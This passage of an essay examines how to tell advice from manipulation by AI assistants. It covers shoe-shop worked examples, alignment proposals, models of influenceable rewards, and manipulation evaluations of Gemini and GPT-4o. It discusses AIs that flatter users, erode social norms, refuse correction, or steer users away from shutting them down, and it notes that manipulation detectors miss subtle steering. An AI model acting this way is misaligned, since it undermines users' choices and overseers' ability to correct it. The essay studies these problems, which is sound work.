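So far, what the shopper wants has stayed fixed. The slick advertisement described earlier makes half of the people who came for red want blue, then gives everyone balanced facts. If we use what shoppers want when they leave, its responsiveness is 0.80, the same as for balanced facts alone. If we use what they wanted on arrival, a is still 0.90 but b rises to ½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.50, so responsiveness is 0.40. Using what they wanted on arrival gives the advertisement a lower score, but it also lowers the score of any conversation that changes what someone wants for the better.

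Max Harms's stopgap makes the comparison with the AI doing nothing only for a person's *final* wants, the things she wants for their own sake, and not for her plans. To separate final wants from plans, Harms divides the mind's planning into a part that models the world, where it makes sense to talk about truth, and a part that judges how desirable different outcomes are. For example, news that a shop is closed changes only the first part.

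Byrnes had considered only two rules. An AI could avoid changing what a person is trying to do right now, which would stop it from telling her that the shop is closed, or it could avoid changing what she would want after ideal reflection. Harms's rule falls between them and lets the AI tell her about the shop. But in the shoe example, nagging and one-sided facts needn't change which colour a shopper wants for its own sake, so the rule allows both. It can also be hard to tell a final want from a plan. A shopper may not know whether she simply likes blue or likes it because she thinks it suits her.

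It also isn't always clear what would count as doing nothing. *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* discusses Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who saw satellite warnings of a missile attack in 1983 and decided not to pass them on. Suppose he would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge, and his robot butler knows this. The butler can serve eggs, serve porridge or let him go hungry, but even hunger will have effects. Armstrong suggests that the butler should know how breakfast affects Petrov's decision but ignore this when choosing, much as an agent does when its objective uses imputed values. One commenter suggests that the butler tell Petrov what it knows, so that he could resist the influence of breakfast if he wanted to, but admits that an AI much more intelligent than people could explain only so much.

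Doing nothing can also be a bad standard. If a cult would recruit someone unless the AI warned her, this standard treats the cult's values as the ones to preserve and penalises the AI for the warning. Harms notes the related oddity that the rule would permit harrowing stories about pigs if the AI needed them to counteract some other pressure and keep her values close to where they would have been without it.

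We could judge the AI's influence by what the person would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking, instead of by what she would want if the AI did nothing. On this test, which Byrnes considers in his post, advice moves her toward those conclusions and manipulation moves her away from them. The AI could then talk with her about the history of philosophy, even if the conversation changes what she cares about. But giving her one-sided facts would be manipulation if they led her to buy shoes she would have rejected with the full story.

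Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but has several doubts. Reflection may not have a well-defined result, and a person with infinite time might go mad. We might not like the result, and it is unclear how many people would end up with true beliefs. An AI that followed this standard might also refuse correction from people as they are now. Byrnes wonders whether the standard defines manipulation at all, or just gives the AI a different goal, closer to learning people's values and pursuing them.

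The test also depends only on the direction in which an influence moves someone. If a surgeon frightens a patient into an operation that she would have chosen after careful thought, he has moved her toward her ideal conclusion, so this counts as advice under the test. The test therefore needs a separate condition on the route, just as responsiveness did.

**Approval by many future selves.** *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by the AI safety research organisation Alignment Research Center, includes a proposal that doesn't depend on a single ideal, in an appendix on subtle manipulation. A commenter on Byrnes's post summarised it, with low confidence. Each action the AI could take leads to a future version of its user, and the AI takes an action only if these future selves, on the whole, like it. The user chooses whom to trust as her near-term successor, that successor chooses the next,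 and so on. Each of them can question an AI that answers honestly. When combining their opinions, the user may ignore selves who have crazy beliefs or who went through something clearly unacceptable.

An advertisement might be so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants the world to be full of paperclips. If an AI showed it to a person, the version of her who saw it would be delighted with that future. But most other versions of her never saw it, and when they ask the honest AI what that future looks like, they hear about the paperclips and hate it. Because they object, the AI doesn't show her the advertisement. The decision therefore doesn't rest on the approval of someone who has been manipulated, since successful brainwashing leaves people grateful.

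The commenter's other example shows how much depends on how we combine opinions. An AI can give someone a series of experiences that make her care more about cats or more about dogs. The first shifts her by ½, the next by ¼, the next by ⅛, and so on. By choosing only experiences that favour cats, the AI could move her almost a full point. If experiences of both kinds are equally likely, her future selves are spread evenly from one point below her current view to one point above it, and most ways of averaging them leave her where she is. But suppose there is only one relevant experience, which moves her a full point toward cats. If we give equal weight to having it and never having it, she moves by half a point. With other weights she moves by a different amount, and it isn't clear which weights are right.

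Counting every action equally would be a mistake, because adding near-copies of one action can change the result. Suppose a shopper wants red, and the assistant can stay silent, give balanced facts, or show her an advertisement that would change her preference. With one future self for each action, her future selves reject the advertisement by two to one. If the assistant has a hundred slightly different versions of the advertisement, they approve of it by a hundred to two.

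The test also assumes that the AI answers honestly, and most of ARC's report is about how hard it is to ensure this. A system trained to answer questions may learn to report what a human would believe instead of the information in the underlying model. ARC thought its methods might work in practice for straightforward cases, but would almost certainly fail for large models that had learned to do their own optimisation. The commenter expects the future-selves test to give garbage results for very superintelligent systems if it relies only on future humans. It might still work if the user could hand over to a trustworthy AI before then.

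### Whether she accepts the change

We could also let the person decide which kinds of change to accept. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, calls such changes *legitimate*. Demski's comments on Byrnes's post start from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle*, which tells a person to trust her own future opinions. In symbols,

P_now(claim | P_later(claim) = r) = r.

A person who learns that she will be 80 per cent sure of something tomorrow should be 80 per cent sure of it today. This principle has exceptions, because people forget things, get drunk and fall for gaslighting. Demski calls a way of changing one's opinions legitimate if it respects the principle and illegitimate otherwise. Many people avoid heroin even though they predict that they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't consider this change in what they want legitimate.

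This test can detect manipulation that relies on selected truths. Suppose a shopper thinks the blue pair and the red pair are equally likely to suit her. If she learns that balanced facts will leave her 80 per cent sure of blue, she already has good reason to favour it. If she learns instead that an hour with a clerk who mentions only the merits of blue will leave her 80 per cent sure, she should stay at about 50 per cent, because the clerk would have had that effect whichever pair suited her. But she can only reason like this if she knows how the clerk chooses his facts, which he may well hide. She could also misjudge whom to trust and consider a cult leader's influence legitimate.

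Demski doesn't claim to have explained what makes a change legitimate and expects the answer to be as complex as human values. It might still be possible to train a fast AI that we don't fully trust to predict where a slow, trustworthy process of changing our opinions would lead. Byrnes agreed that "legitimate" is probably a better word than "non-manipulative" for what people want here, but thought it still described a complicated mixture of desires, not a precise definition.

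Consent is a simpler test. One commenter pointed out that people can agree to be manipulated, and that we then call it guidance, therapy or life coaching. Another suggested that an AI could freely change a person's beliefs, and therefore her plans, by making honest predictions, but would need her explicit permission to change her preferences. This commenter would probably agree to let an AI make them enjoy salads more than burgers, but would want it to ask first.

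This seems right for drastic changes. But another participant replied that quite a few people who agree to therapy or coaching later feel manipulated. They agreed because they expected to be glad of the changes, but that didn't give the therapist permission to do whatever they liked. Consent to particular methods may work better. In a variation on the Petrov case from Armstrong's thread, a clairvoyant and Petrov agree on rules for a conversation. The clairvoyant may ask how he feels about hypothetical situations but may not insult him to make him feel ashamed. Even so, people can't agree beforehand to every change a conversation might bring, because they often don't know it will change what they care about.

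An AI could also keep asking for consent. One commenter on Byrnes's post imagined an AI that admits to liking pink ponies and says it will keep describing futures in ways that make ponies sound wonderful. The user can accept this or tell it to stop. Another commenter thought such an AI could still look for ways to get more ponies without the user ever recognising the manipulation. It might steer her away from asking the question that would lead her to shut it down, or arrange for someone else to be in charge of asking. She would call this severe manipulation if she could watch the conversation from outside, but she might have no complaint while taking part in it.

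### Whether there is anything to define

Byrnes thinks these difficulties may have a common cause. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that our everyday distinction between advice and manipulation relies on an incoherent idea of free will. When we watch someone drink coffee, we can't predict exactly how she will move her arm, but we expect the coffee to reach her mouth. We explain this by saying that she wants coffee, and we intuitively treat that want as if nothing caused it. We think about our own choices in the same way, so discovering what caused them seems to make them less free. For example, someone who learns that a hormone from her empty stomach is making her want food may feel a little like a puppet.

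According to Byrnes, we judge manipulation by tracing an action back to the free will that started it. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the act to Bob's will, not yours. But even our deepest wants depend on biology and circumstances, so the tracing has no natural place to stop. Byrnes adds that we tend to say "counsel" when we like an influence and "manipulation" when we don't. People who learn to influence others usually call what they do inspiration or leadership.

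He worries that the better a very capable AI can model people, the less sense it will see in the idea that their choices are really theirs. Programmers don't worry about whether they are letting their code express itself, and the AI may come to see people in a similar way. A concern about manipulation would then do little to restrain it.

Several commenters replied that we can describe wants and beliefs without uncaused free will. One defined deception as communicating falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give someone else false beliefs, which that person then acts on in a way that serves the deceiver's preferences. Another borrowed from control theory, in which a system controls for something if it acts to reduce the gap between how things are and some target. A thermostat does this for temperature, and nobody thinks its behaviour is uncaused. Byrnes accepted that a confused everyday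 idea can overlap with a precise one, but said he wanted people to be open to the possibility that manipulation has no precise definition.

I think these replies defeat the argument about free will. Even if the shopper's want has any number of causes and the assistant knows all of them, responsiveness is still 0.80 for balanced facts and 0 for pressure toward blue. These numbers depend on what would happen if her want were different, and predicting her perfectly doesn't change that. A capable AI could therefore keep this distinction however well it understood people, though this doesn't show that it would care about it.

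The replies are less convincing when an influence changes what someone wants. The definition of deception takes both parties' preferences as given, and responsiveness needs a want to start from. We then have to decide which causes of a new want are acceptable, and people disagree about this even when they aren't confused about free will. Byrnes's pessimism seems more justified here. He considers a definition of agency, based on Demski's work, under which we recognise an agent when we can predict its ends more easily than its means. A person whom an AI had brainwashed into wanting paperclips would still count as an agent if her plans for making them were clever enough.

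One commenter argued that a precise idea of non-manipulation must exist because any general intelligence would need it. Such a mind solves a large problem by giving smaller ones to parts of itself, and its plans would fail if those parts kept overwriting each other's goals. Byrnes doubted that minds are so neatly divided. Someone with ten minutes to dry a sweater before going out still has the evening in mind, so she doesn't shrink the sweater in a hot dryer. The commenter answered that people do lose sight of their larger goals in this way. Even if the argument works, it establishes only that a definition exists, not what it is, as the commenter admitted.

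Other commenters thought that we don't need a precise definition of manipulation, because some cases are clear and people can judge the rest. This is surely true for many purposes. For example, a shop can forbid its staff to invent deadlines without defining manipulation. Byrnes's main worry about relying on human judgement is that an AI might gradually change it. If the AI aims both to reach a certain outcome and to respect people's standards, it could shift those standards a little at a time, with each step looking like good advice to them.

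Clear cases also protect people less when the AI looks harder for unclear ones. An assistant trained on examples of nagging and false deadlines may well stop using both. But if it still gains by selling blue shoes, it has a reason to look for a tactic the examples don't cover, and an obvious one would be to carefully choose which true facts to mention.

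## Setting how much the route counts against helpfulness

Even a designer who could always tell advice from manipulation would have to decide how much helpfulness an assistant should give up to avoid manipulating someone. A path-specific objective doesn't settle this, because it removes the credit for pressure but an agent may still do something harmful that earns credit in another way, as in the game with the narrow path along the river. A designer who wants more protection could ban some routes absolutely, apply a fixed penalty for using them, or ban them unless enough harm is at stake.

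### The price in the shoe shop

Pressure toward the colour the assistant predicts a shopper wants satisfies 95 shoppers in 100, and balanced facts satisfy 90. Suppose a satisfied shopper counts as 1 and the assistant loses λ whenever it uses pressure. It will give the facts if

0.90 > 0.95 − λ, which means λ > 0.05.

With this penalty, the designer accepts that one more shopper in twenty will go home with the wrong shoes so that none are pressured. If the shoes were harder to understand and giving shoppers the facts satisfied only 70 in 100, the penalty would have to exceed 0.25 to prevent pressure, and one more shopper in four would go home with the wrong pair.

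A penalty that is large enough today may be too small later, because pressure works better as the assistant's predictions improve. If giving people the facts satisfies 90 in 100 of them, pressure does better only if the assistant predicts correctly more than 94 per cent of the time. The threshold drops to about 72 per cent if the facts satisfy only 70 in 100.

The assistant's skill at explaining matters just as much. With a penalty of 0.10, it will inform shoppers if its explanations satisfy 90 in 100 and pressure them if its explanations satisfy only 70. Better explanations can therefore protect shoppers without a higher penalty. But pressure has its greatest advantage over explanation with people who find facts hard to use, perhaps because they are frightened or are reading in a second language, so a single penalty for everyone protects them least.

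### What happens as the stakes rise

The table shows what an assistant would do under each rule if the same percentages applied to more serious decisions. The value of the right pair of shoes is set at 1. The other values, the penalty and the threshold are invented.

| Value of the right choice | Expected gain from pressure | Absolute ban | Fixed penalty of 0.10 | Ban that lifts at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
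| 1 | 0.05 | Facts | Facts | Facts |
| 10 | 0.5 | Facts | Pressure | Facts |
| 10,000 | 500 | Facts | Pressure | Pressure |

With the fixed penalty, the assistant starts using pressure once the right choice is worth more than twice as much as a pair of shoes. It would respect someone buying shoes and pressure someone choosing a cancer treatment. This is nearly the opposite of medical ethics, which requires informed consent for serious decisions. The designer could instead make the penalty proportional to the stakes, so that a success achieved by pressure always loses a tenth of its value. The assistant would then give facts in all three rows, but it would still use pressure, whatever the stakes, if facts satisfied only 70 people in 100.

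Nobody can bargain away an absolute ban on manipulation, but an assistant can rarely be certain that a message doesn't manipulate. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) raises this difficulty for absolute rules in general. If the ban covered every message that might manipulate someone, the assistant could say almost nothing. If it covered only messages with more than a 5 per cent chance of manipulating, the assistant could send twenty messages with a 4 per cent chance each. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one message manipulates is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 per cent.

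The case for allowing exceptions to a ban comes from emergencies. Suppose a man is about to drive home drunk, and an assistant can either explain the danger or tell him falsely that his car has a flat tyre. If the lie is much more likely to stop him, many people would want the assistant to lie. Nozick left open whether side constraints hold even when breaking one would avert "catastrophic moral horror". A commenter on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* had a milder version of this intuition, finding it more acceptable to try very hard to convince an unwilling person, even without being certain, if the consequences of failing were severe enough.

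Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, and behaviour changes abruptly when the stakes cross it. With stakes of 999, the assistant in the table gives up an expected gain of about 50 to avoid pressure, but at 1,000 it will use pressure for any gain at all. The designer could smooth this change by keeping a penalty above the threshold. Alternatively, the threshold could apply to the expected gain from pressure instead of the total value at stake, but for a single decision that is equivalent to a fixed penalty.

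False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a real emergency, and the assistant recognises every one but also mistakes one in every 1,000 ordinary conversations for an emergency. Then about ten out of every eleven times the ban lifts, there is no emergency. People who want the assistant to manipulate someone will also learn to claim there is an emergency. A threshold therefore seems safer if the assistant needs outside confirmation before it acts, although there may not be time for that when someone is about to drive drunk.

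### What people will pay to decide for themselves

It is hard to measure how much people value making their own decisions, which a designer might want to know in order to set the penalty. Someone may keep a decision only because she expects to make it better than anyone else would. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) describes an experiment designed to separate the two motives.

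One participant, the principal, could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or hand both decisions to another participant, the agent. More effort made success more likely but cost the decision-maker more money. The principal named the lowest effort from the agent at which she would give up control. At that effort, keeping control and giving it up should have seemed equally good to her.

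Each option amounted to a lottery, with a given chance of a given payment. Later in the experiment, the researchers offered her the same two lotteries with control no longer at stake, and measured how much guaranteed money each was worth to her. If she had cared only about the money, the two amounts would have matched. On average, principals valued the lottery from giving up control about 17 per cent more, so they had demanded a premium for handing over the decision. The premium varied with the stakes and with how far the two participants' interests conflicted.

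Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023), in *The intrinsic value of decision rights*, repeated the experiment and got very similar results for individuals. They also let teams make the decisions and found no overall difference between teams and individuals.

Other studies have looked for the same preference using different designs. *Choosing (not) to Choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) first measures how a person weighs risks and prizes when the way of deciding is fixed and costs nothing, to separate her taste for choosing from her taste for the results. An earlier version, *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (2023), found the preference in a large online sample, with substantial differences between people. *A cross-country study of preferences for choice autonomy* (Freundt and Herz, 2025) found that it was widespread in general population samples from nine countries but differed starkly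 between them. Within countries, it was stronger among people who cared more about self-reliance and personal identity.

If we apply the 17 per cent premium to the shoe shop, a shopper would rather choose for herself than hand the choice to an assistant that is right 95 times in 100, as long as choosing from balanced facts would leave her satisfied at least 81 times in 100 (0.95 ÷ 1.17). She would keep the decision at 90 times in 100 and hand it over at 70.

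But this figure doesn't measure how much people object to pressure, because the principals gave up control openly and on their own terms. A shopper whom the assistant pressures never agreed to the pressure, and she still makes the decision at the till. She might happily let the assistant choose for her and still hate being nagged. We therefore learn more from the experiment about when an assistant should offer to decide for someone than about when it may manipulate them.

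The differences between people are also a reason not to use one average weight for everyone. A designer could let each user set her own weight, but an assistant that benefits from a low weight would then have a reason to talk her into lowering it. What someone would give up for respect may also differ from what others owe her. For example, a patient who would give up nothing to make her own medical decisions hasn't thereby given her surgeon permission to trick her.

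### The cost of not caring what people believe

Refusing to use pressure loses five points in the shoe shop, but some ways of preventing manipulation would lose much more. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes objects that an AI with no preference about what people end up wanting would explain things badly, like a teacher who didn't care whether anyone understood. This matters so much to him because he thinks the most important use of very capable AI is to discover truths about the world, especially about how to make such AI safe, and explain them to people. He would prefer something like a "disagreeable nerd" who wants people to understand.

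In the shoe shop example, suppose an assistant that doesn't care what the shopper believes reads her a leaflet, which satisfies 70 shoppers in 100, while one that checks what she has understood satisfies 90. Indifference then lowers the share of satisfied shoppers by 20 percentage points, four times as much as giving up pressure does. It also raises the penalty needed to rule out pressure from 0.05 to 0.25.

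The commenter who suggested aiming at understanding but not at the conclusion replied that if the AI found powerful arguments that another system was dangerous, it would make sure people fully understood them. If a bias still led people to dismiss the arguments, the AI would not try to get around it. In the shop, the assistant might ask the shopper to give the best case for each pair, correct her mistakes, and then let her choose.

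This answers much of Byrnes's objection, because the teacher he describes mainly needs to care about understanding. It works less well where understanding nearly always leads to agreement. Someone who fully understands a proof will nearly always accept its conclusion, so an AI that aims for understanding is in practice aiming for agreement too. Understanding can also change what someone wants. If the shopper learns how the factory treats its workers, she may no longer want the shoes. The assistant can help her understand this without trying to put her off, but someone has to decide whether the factory is one of the things she should understand.

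Another commenter proposed letting AIs influence people's beliefs only in certain permitted ways, chiefly on questions people have asked. For example, an AI might help a company write the document on how its future models should behave. It could explain the relevant considerations, but it would ignore what the company might do as a result of believing them. The commenter conceded that this would make some of the AI's help worse, but thought that answering people's questions would still achieve a great deal.

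The proposal also allows some unrequested advice. If the AI thought the usual reading of the document would work out badly, it could leave a note explaining why, in terms a person could follow, but it should not frame the whole discussion to get a different document. The exception for unrequested advice seems necessary, since a shopper may not think to ask whether the red pair leaks. The rule also needs a separate requirement of balance, because if she asks only what is good about the blue pair, the assistant could give one-sided facts and still keep to her question.

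A third commenter raised another problem with Byrnes's disagreeable nerd, which is that a sincere conspiracy theorist also wants people to understand, notices their doubts and looks for better ways to explain. Being either one feels the same from the inside, so an AI can't tell which it is by examining its own motives. The commenter suggested giving weight to whether the listener wants to hear more, which would at least limit how long a mistaken AI could keep pressing its views on someone who isn't interested.

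### When the AI can change what a person wants

So far, we have measured helpfulness by a fixed want, such as the colour a shopper came in for. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an AI's actions can change the standard by which a person judges them. In its opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant whose goal is her eventual satisfaction could calm her worries about her health and support her unhealthy eating, and she would be truly satisfied.

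In their model, a person can be in various *cognitive states*, which include her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, which scores everything the AI might do, including what it does while she is in another state. The AI's actions affect both the world and which state she enters next. The AI influences her if her states develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. This definition covers side effects as well as influence the AI gains from, so it is broader than the incentive to influence in Everitt and colleagues' diagrams.

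Consider Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. Each day, an AI can either show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. The original Bob scores a day without conspiracy theories at 10 and a day with them at −100. The converted Bob scores a day without them at −100 and a day with them at 100. Over three days, the totals are as follows.

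| What the AI does | Scored by the original Bob | Scored by the converted Bob | Scored each day by Bob as he then is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shows him conspiracy theories | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always shows him conspiracy theories | −300 | 300 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

If we add up how Bob feels each day, the AI should convert him. On the first day he hates what he sees, but by the third day his new enthusiasm has more than made up for it.

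This also shows a weakness in one-off penalties. Over n days, always showing Bob the conspiracy theories scores 100n − 200 and never showing them scores 10n. If the designer subtracts 1,000 for converting Bob, converting him still scores higher once the AI plans at least 14 days ahead. To prevent this however far ahead the AI plans, the designer would have to subtract at least 90 for every day of conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for a class of simple settings where a person can change only once. If the changed person would give higher scores on average in the long run, an AI that adds up her scores has an incentive to change her if it plans far enough ahead.

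They compare eight notions of what an AI should maximise. The table shows what each recommends for Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories and the AI plans at least three days ahead.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Show Bob the theories? | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | Yes | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
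| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Yes | Ignores what she wanted before the influence |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | No | Can keep her from changing her mind |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the AI | No | Gives up on improving on that path, and can still push her off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how she develops | No | Often allows only inaction |
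| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | No | Misses long-term costs and benefits |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that the designer picks | Depends on the version | The designer has to know which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her, none of whom may do worse than without the AI | No | Often allows only inaction |

Developers commonly train language models on human ratings in a way that is close to final reward, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why models flatter people.

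Six of the eight notions can protect Bob, but they do less well in other cases. Derek, a character Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet, but if his AI assistant encourages him, he becomes one and hates it. The assistant should still encourage him if it is judged by his initial wants. The same is true under natural shifts reward, because without the assistant he would have gone on longing to be a poet. Carroll and colleagues consider Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective similar to this notion. The assistant gains nothing from changing what Derek wants, but it still changes him by giving him what he asked for.

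Making an AI short-sighted doesn't solve the problem either. Optimizing for myopic reward protects the original Bob but also favors pushing Derek into poetry. It would also favor showing clickbait to a reader who enjoys it today, even though she will trust the recommendations less tomorrow. An AI that looked further ahead would account for this loss of trust, and YouTube explored longer planning partly for that reason. But looking further ahead also gives an AI more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from doing so.

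Constrained real-time reward amounts to an absolute ban on influencing how a person's wants develop. In most of the paper's examples, it allows only inaction. ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability) is more flexible, since it allows influence that every version of the person would welcome. It considers only policies that leave no version worse off than inaction would, and picks one that can't be improved for some version without making another worse off. This resembles the shoe shop rule that no shopper, whatever she wants, may do worse than she would under silence. Balanced facts passed that test easily. But when an AI can change someone deeply, her different selves often disagree about whether it should, and then ParetoUD also allows only inaction.

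The caution looks sensible for Bob but less so for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want this while she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues gave her the same numbers as Bob. If nudging Diana is right and converting Bob is wrong, no rule based only on the numbers can get both cases right.

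One could object that the numbers omit things that matter, such as whether Diana asked for a trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that the descriptions are incomplete but doubt that designers could ever collect everything relevant. In their model, a person can't directly score the change from one cognitive state to another, and they suggest that allowing this might capture autonomy better. Bob could then object to how he became a conspiracy theorist, and Diana could approve of how she got off the couch. Their results count against eight ways of choosing whose judgement to satisfy, but they don't rule out a preference about the route. Anyone using such a preference would still have to decide what to do when Bob, once converted, approves of how it happened.

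Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

### When a strong goal wears down the norms

Respect for autonomy depends partly on social norms, and an AI could change these too. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes describes an AI with two kinds of motivation, loosely modelled on human ones. It wants people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, and it takes pride in following social norms and respecting people's preferences. By itself, the first motive might lead it to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Byrnes hopes the second would prevent this, but worries the first would eventually outweigh it.

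This could happen without the AI breaking any norm, because the AI could gradually shift the norms themselves, even unintentionally. Suppose the shoe assistant bases its penalty for pressure on people's current views, and the penalty starts at 0.10. Each round of conversations makes people more tolerant of pressure, which lowers the penalty by 2 per cent. After 35 rounds the penalty has fallen below 0.05, and the assistant starts to pressure shoppers, which people now approve of. An absolute ban could erode in the same way if people gradually came to count fewer things as pressure.

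The designer could fix the penalty at its original value, but then the assistant would ignore any moral progress people made. This is the same choice between initial and real-time reward that arose with Bob, but for a whole society. Carroll and colleagues think their model could easily extend to changing social values.

One commenter on Byrnes's post proposed that the AI should judge whole possible futures, including how people came to hold their views, instead of asking whether the people in each future would approve. A future in which the AI had slowly talked everyone into accepting pressure would then score badly, however happy they were with it. But the AI would have to examine the history as closely as the results, or it could miss manipulation. The commenter also noted that an AI will usually plan one step at a time, because imagining the whole future takes too much computation, and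 didn't know how to divide the judgement into steps without favouring one motive over the other.

Byrnes sees some hope here. The part of the AI that cares about norms might notice that the AI's behaviour was steadily changing human judgement, and object. But it might not, and he is unsure how bad the problem is. Another commenter replied that this part would be right to object, since most people would think such an AI was tricking them.

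Another response is to weaken the goal about results. One commenter liked a formula for virtue in which an honest agent promotes honesty, but only by honest means. An AI built this way would have no separate goal that could undermine the norm. Byrnes doubts that it would accomplish enough. He thinks climate campaigners who want climate change to stop make more of a difference than those who think campaigning is virtuous. He holds this view tentatively, and bases it on his impression of which people succeed.

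The AI could also keep its goal but care only about the near future. Another commenter suggested a limit of about five years, so that the AI would never benefit from slowly reshaping society. That might prevent the slowest kind of erosion, but the shoe assistant needed only 35 rounds of conversations, which a busy shop could get through in weeks. The commenter who wanted AIs to influence people only on the questions those people asked shared the worry about erosion, and suggested keeping the places where people deliberate separate from those where they compete. In the shop, an assistant with blue shoes to sell would then have no part in discussing how much pressure a shop may use.

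## Testing whether an AI assistant respects people's choices

However much weight a designer gives to the route, someone has to check how the finished assistant affects people. An observer can rarely see the route, because the observer can't see why the assistant chose a message or why the shopper acted on it. But the observer can record the messages and what the shopper believes and buys, then see how these change when the assistant has a different goal or the shopper wants something different. Each measure is a proxy for a different condition on the route, and each is wrong in some cases.

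| What the observer measures | Condition it stands in for | Case in the shoe shop that it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative tactics in the messages | The influence doesn't bypass or impair her reasoning | Passes one-sided true facts |
| Change in her beliefs or actions | The influence has little effect by any route | Flags balanced facts, which change what many shoppers buy |
| Change in the messages when the assistant's goal changes | The assistant doesn't choose messages for their effect on its goal | Passes an assistant that nags whatever its goal is |
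| Change in her choices when her wants change | Her own wants shape the outcome | Passes pressure toward the colour she is predicted to want |

### Tactics and their effects

Researchers at Google DeepMind measured the first two separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine experiments on the model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first rated their view of a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the topic with Gemini for at least five exchanges, while Gemini followed a hidden instruction to argue for one side. For about half of them, the researchers also instructed Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics. For the rest, they instructed it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

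Afterwards, participants rated their view again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, for example, they could sign a petition and give part of their bonus payment to a campaign group. (The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements.)

Another language model searched Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini was instructed to use such tactics, and in 8.8 per cent when Gemini had a side to argue for but wasn't instructed to use them.

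More tactics didn't reliably produce more influence. In the policy experiments, both versions of Gemini had more effect than the cards on three of four measures, but the two versions didn't differ significantly. In finance, the version with tactics was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing views or getting people to stake their bonus. In health, the version with tactics reversed more views than the other version or the cards did, and the version without tactics strengthened fewer views than the cards did.

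People changed their minds less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other people. These are only correlations, so stubborn participants may have provoked the appeals to fear. Results for participants in India differed significantly from those for participants in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

For a preference about routes, counting tactics comes closer to what matters, because a guilt trip counts even if it fails. The measures of influence are also hard to interpret. Because the cards were one-sided too, these measures show how much a conversation with Gemini adds to one-sided reading. Without a group that received balanced facts, we can't tell how many people changed their minds for good reasons. The researchers therefore call this result "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy.

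A better way of detecting manipulation might still predict its effects. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. They then talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. In some conditions the model had a hidden aim that served its owner, such as making the user depend on it or spend more. In others its hidden aim served the user, or it had none. In half of the conditions, the model also had a profile of the participant.

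Shen and colleagues then scored the conversations using four published methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, and compared the scores with how far each person's rating had moved. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with the size of the change (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137. Language models' predictions of each person's new rating did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but were still off by 14 to 17 points on average.

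The detectors may still do their own task well. But as Shen and colleagues point out, manipulative language doesn't always change people's minds, and subtle steering can change them without triggering a detector. So a company can't conclude that its assistant hardly influences anyone just because it finds few manipulative tactics in its transcripts.

### Ordinary requests

In both of those studies, the researchers usually gave the model an aim. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, looked instead at how 25 models answer requests when nobody has told them to influence the user. They used a language model to write the requests and kept 500 for each of six behaviours. Another model scored each reply, starting at 10 points and subtracting some for particular faults. For example, a reply that should help a student work something out loses 7 points if it gives the final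 answer. The table shows average scores as percentages.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24.2 |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value that conflicts with an ordinary benefit | 42.1 |
| Correct misinformation | Writes a paragraph containing one false claim | 39.6 |
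| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2 |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5 |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0 |

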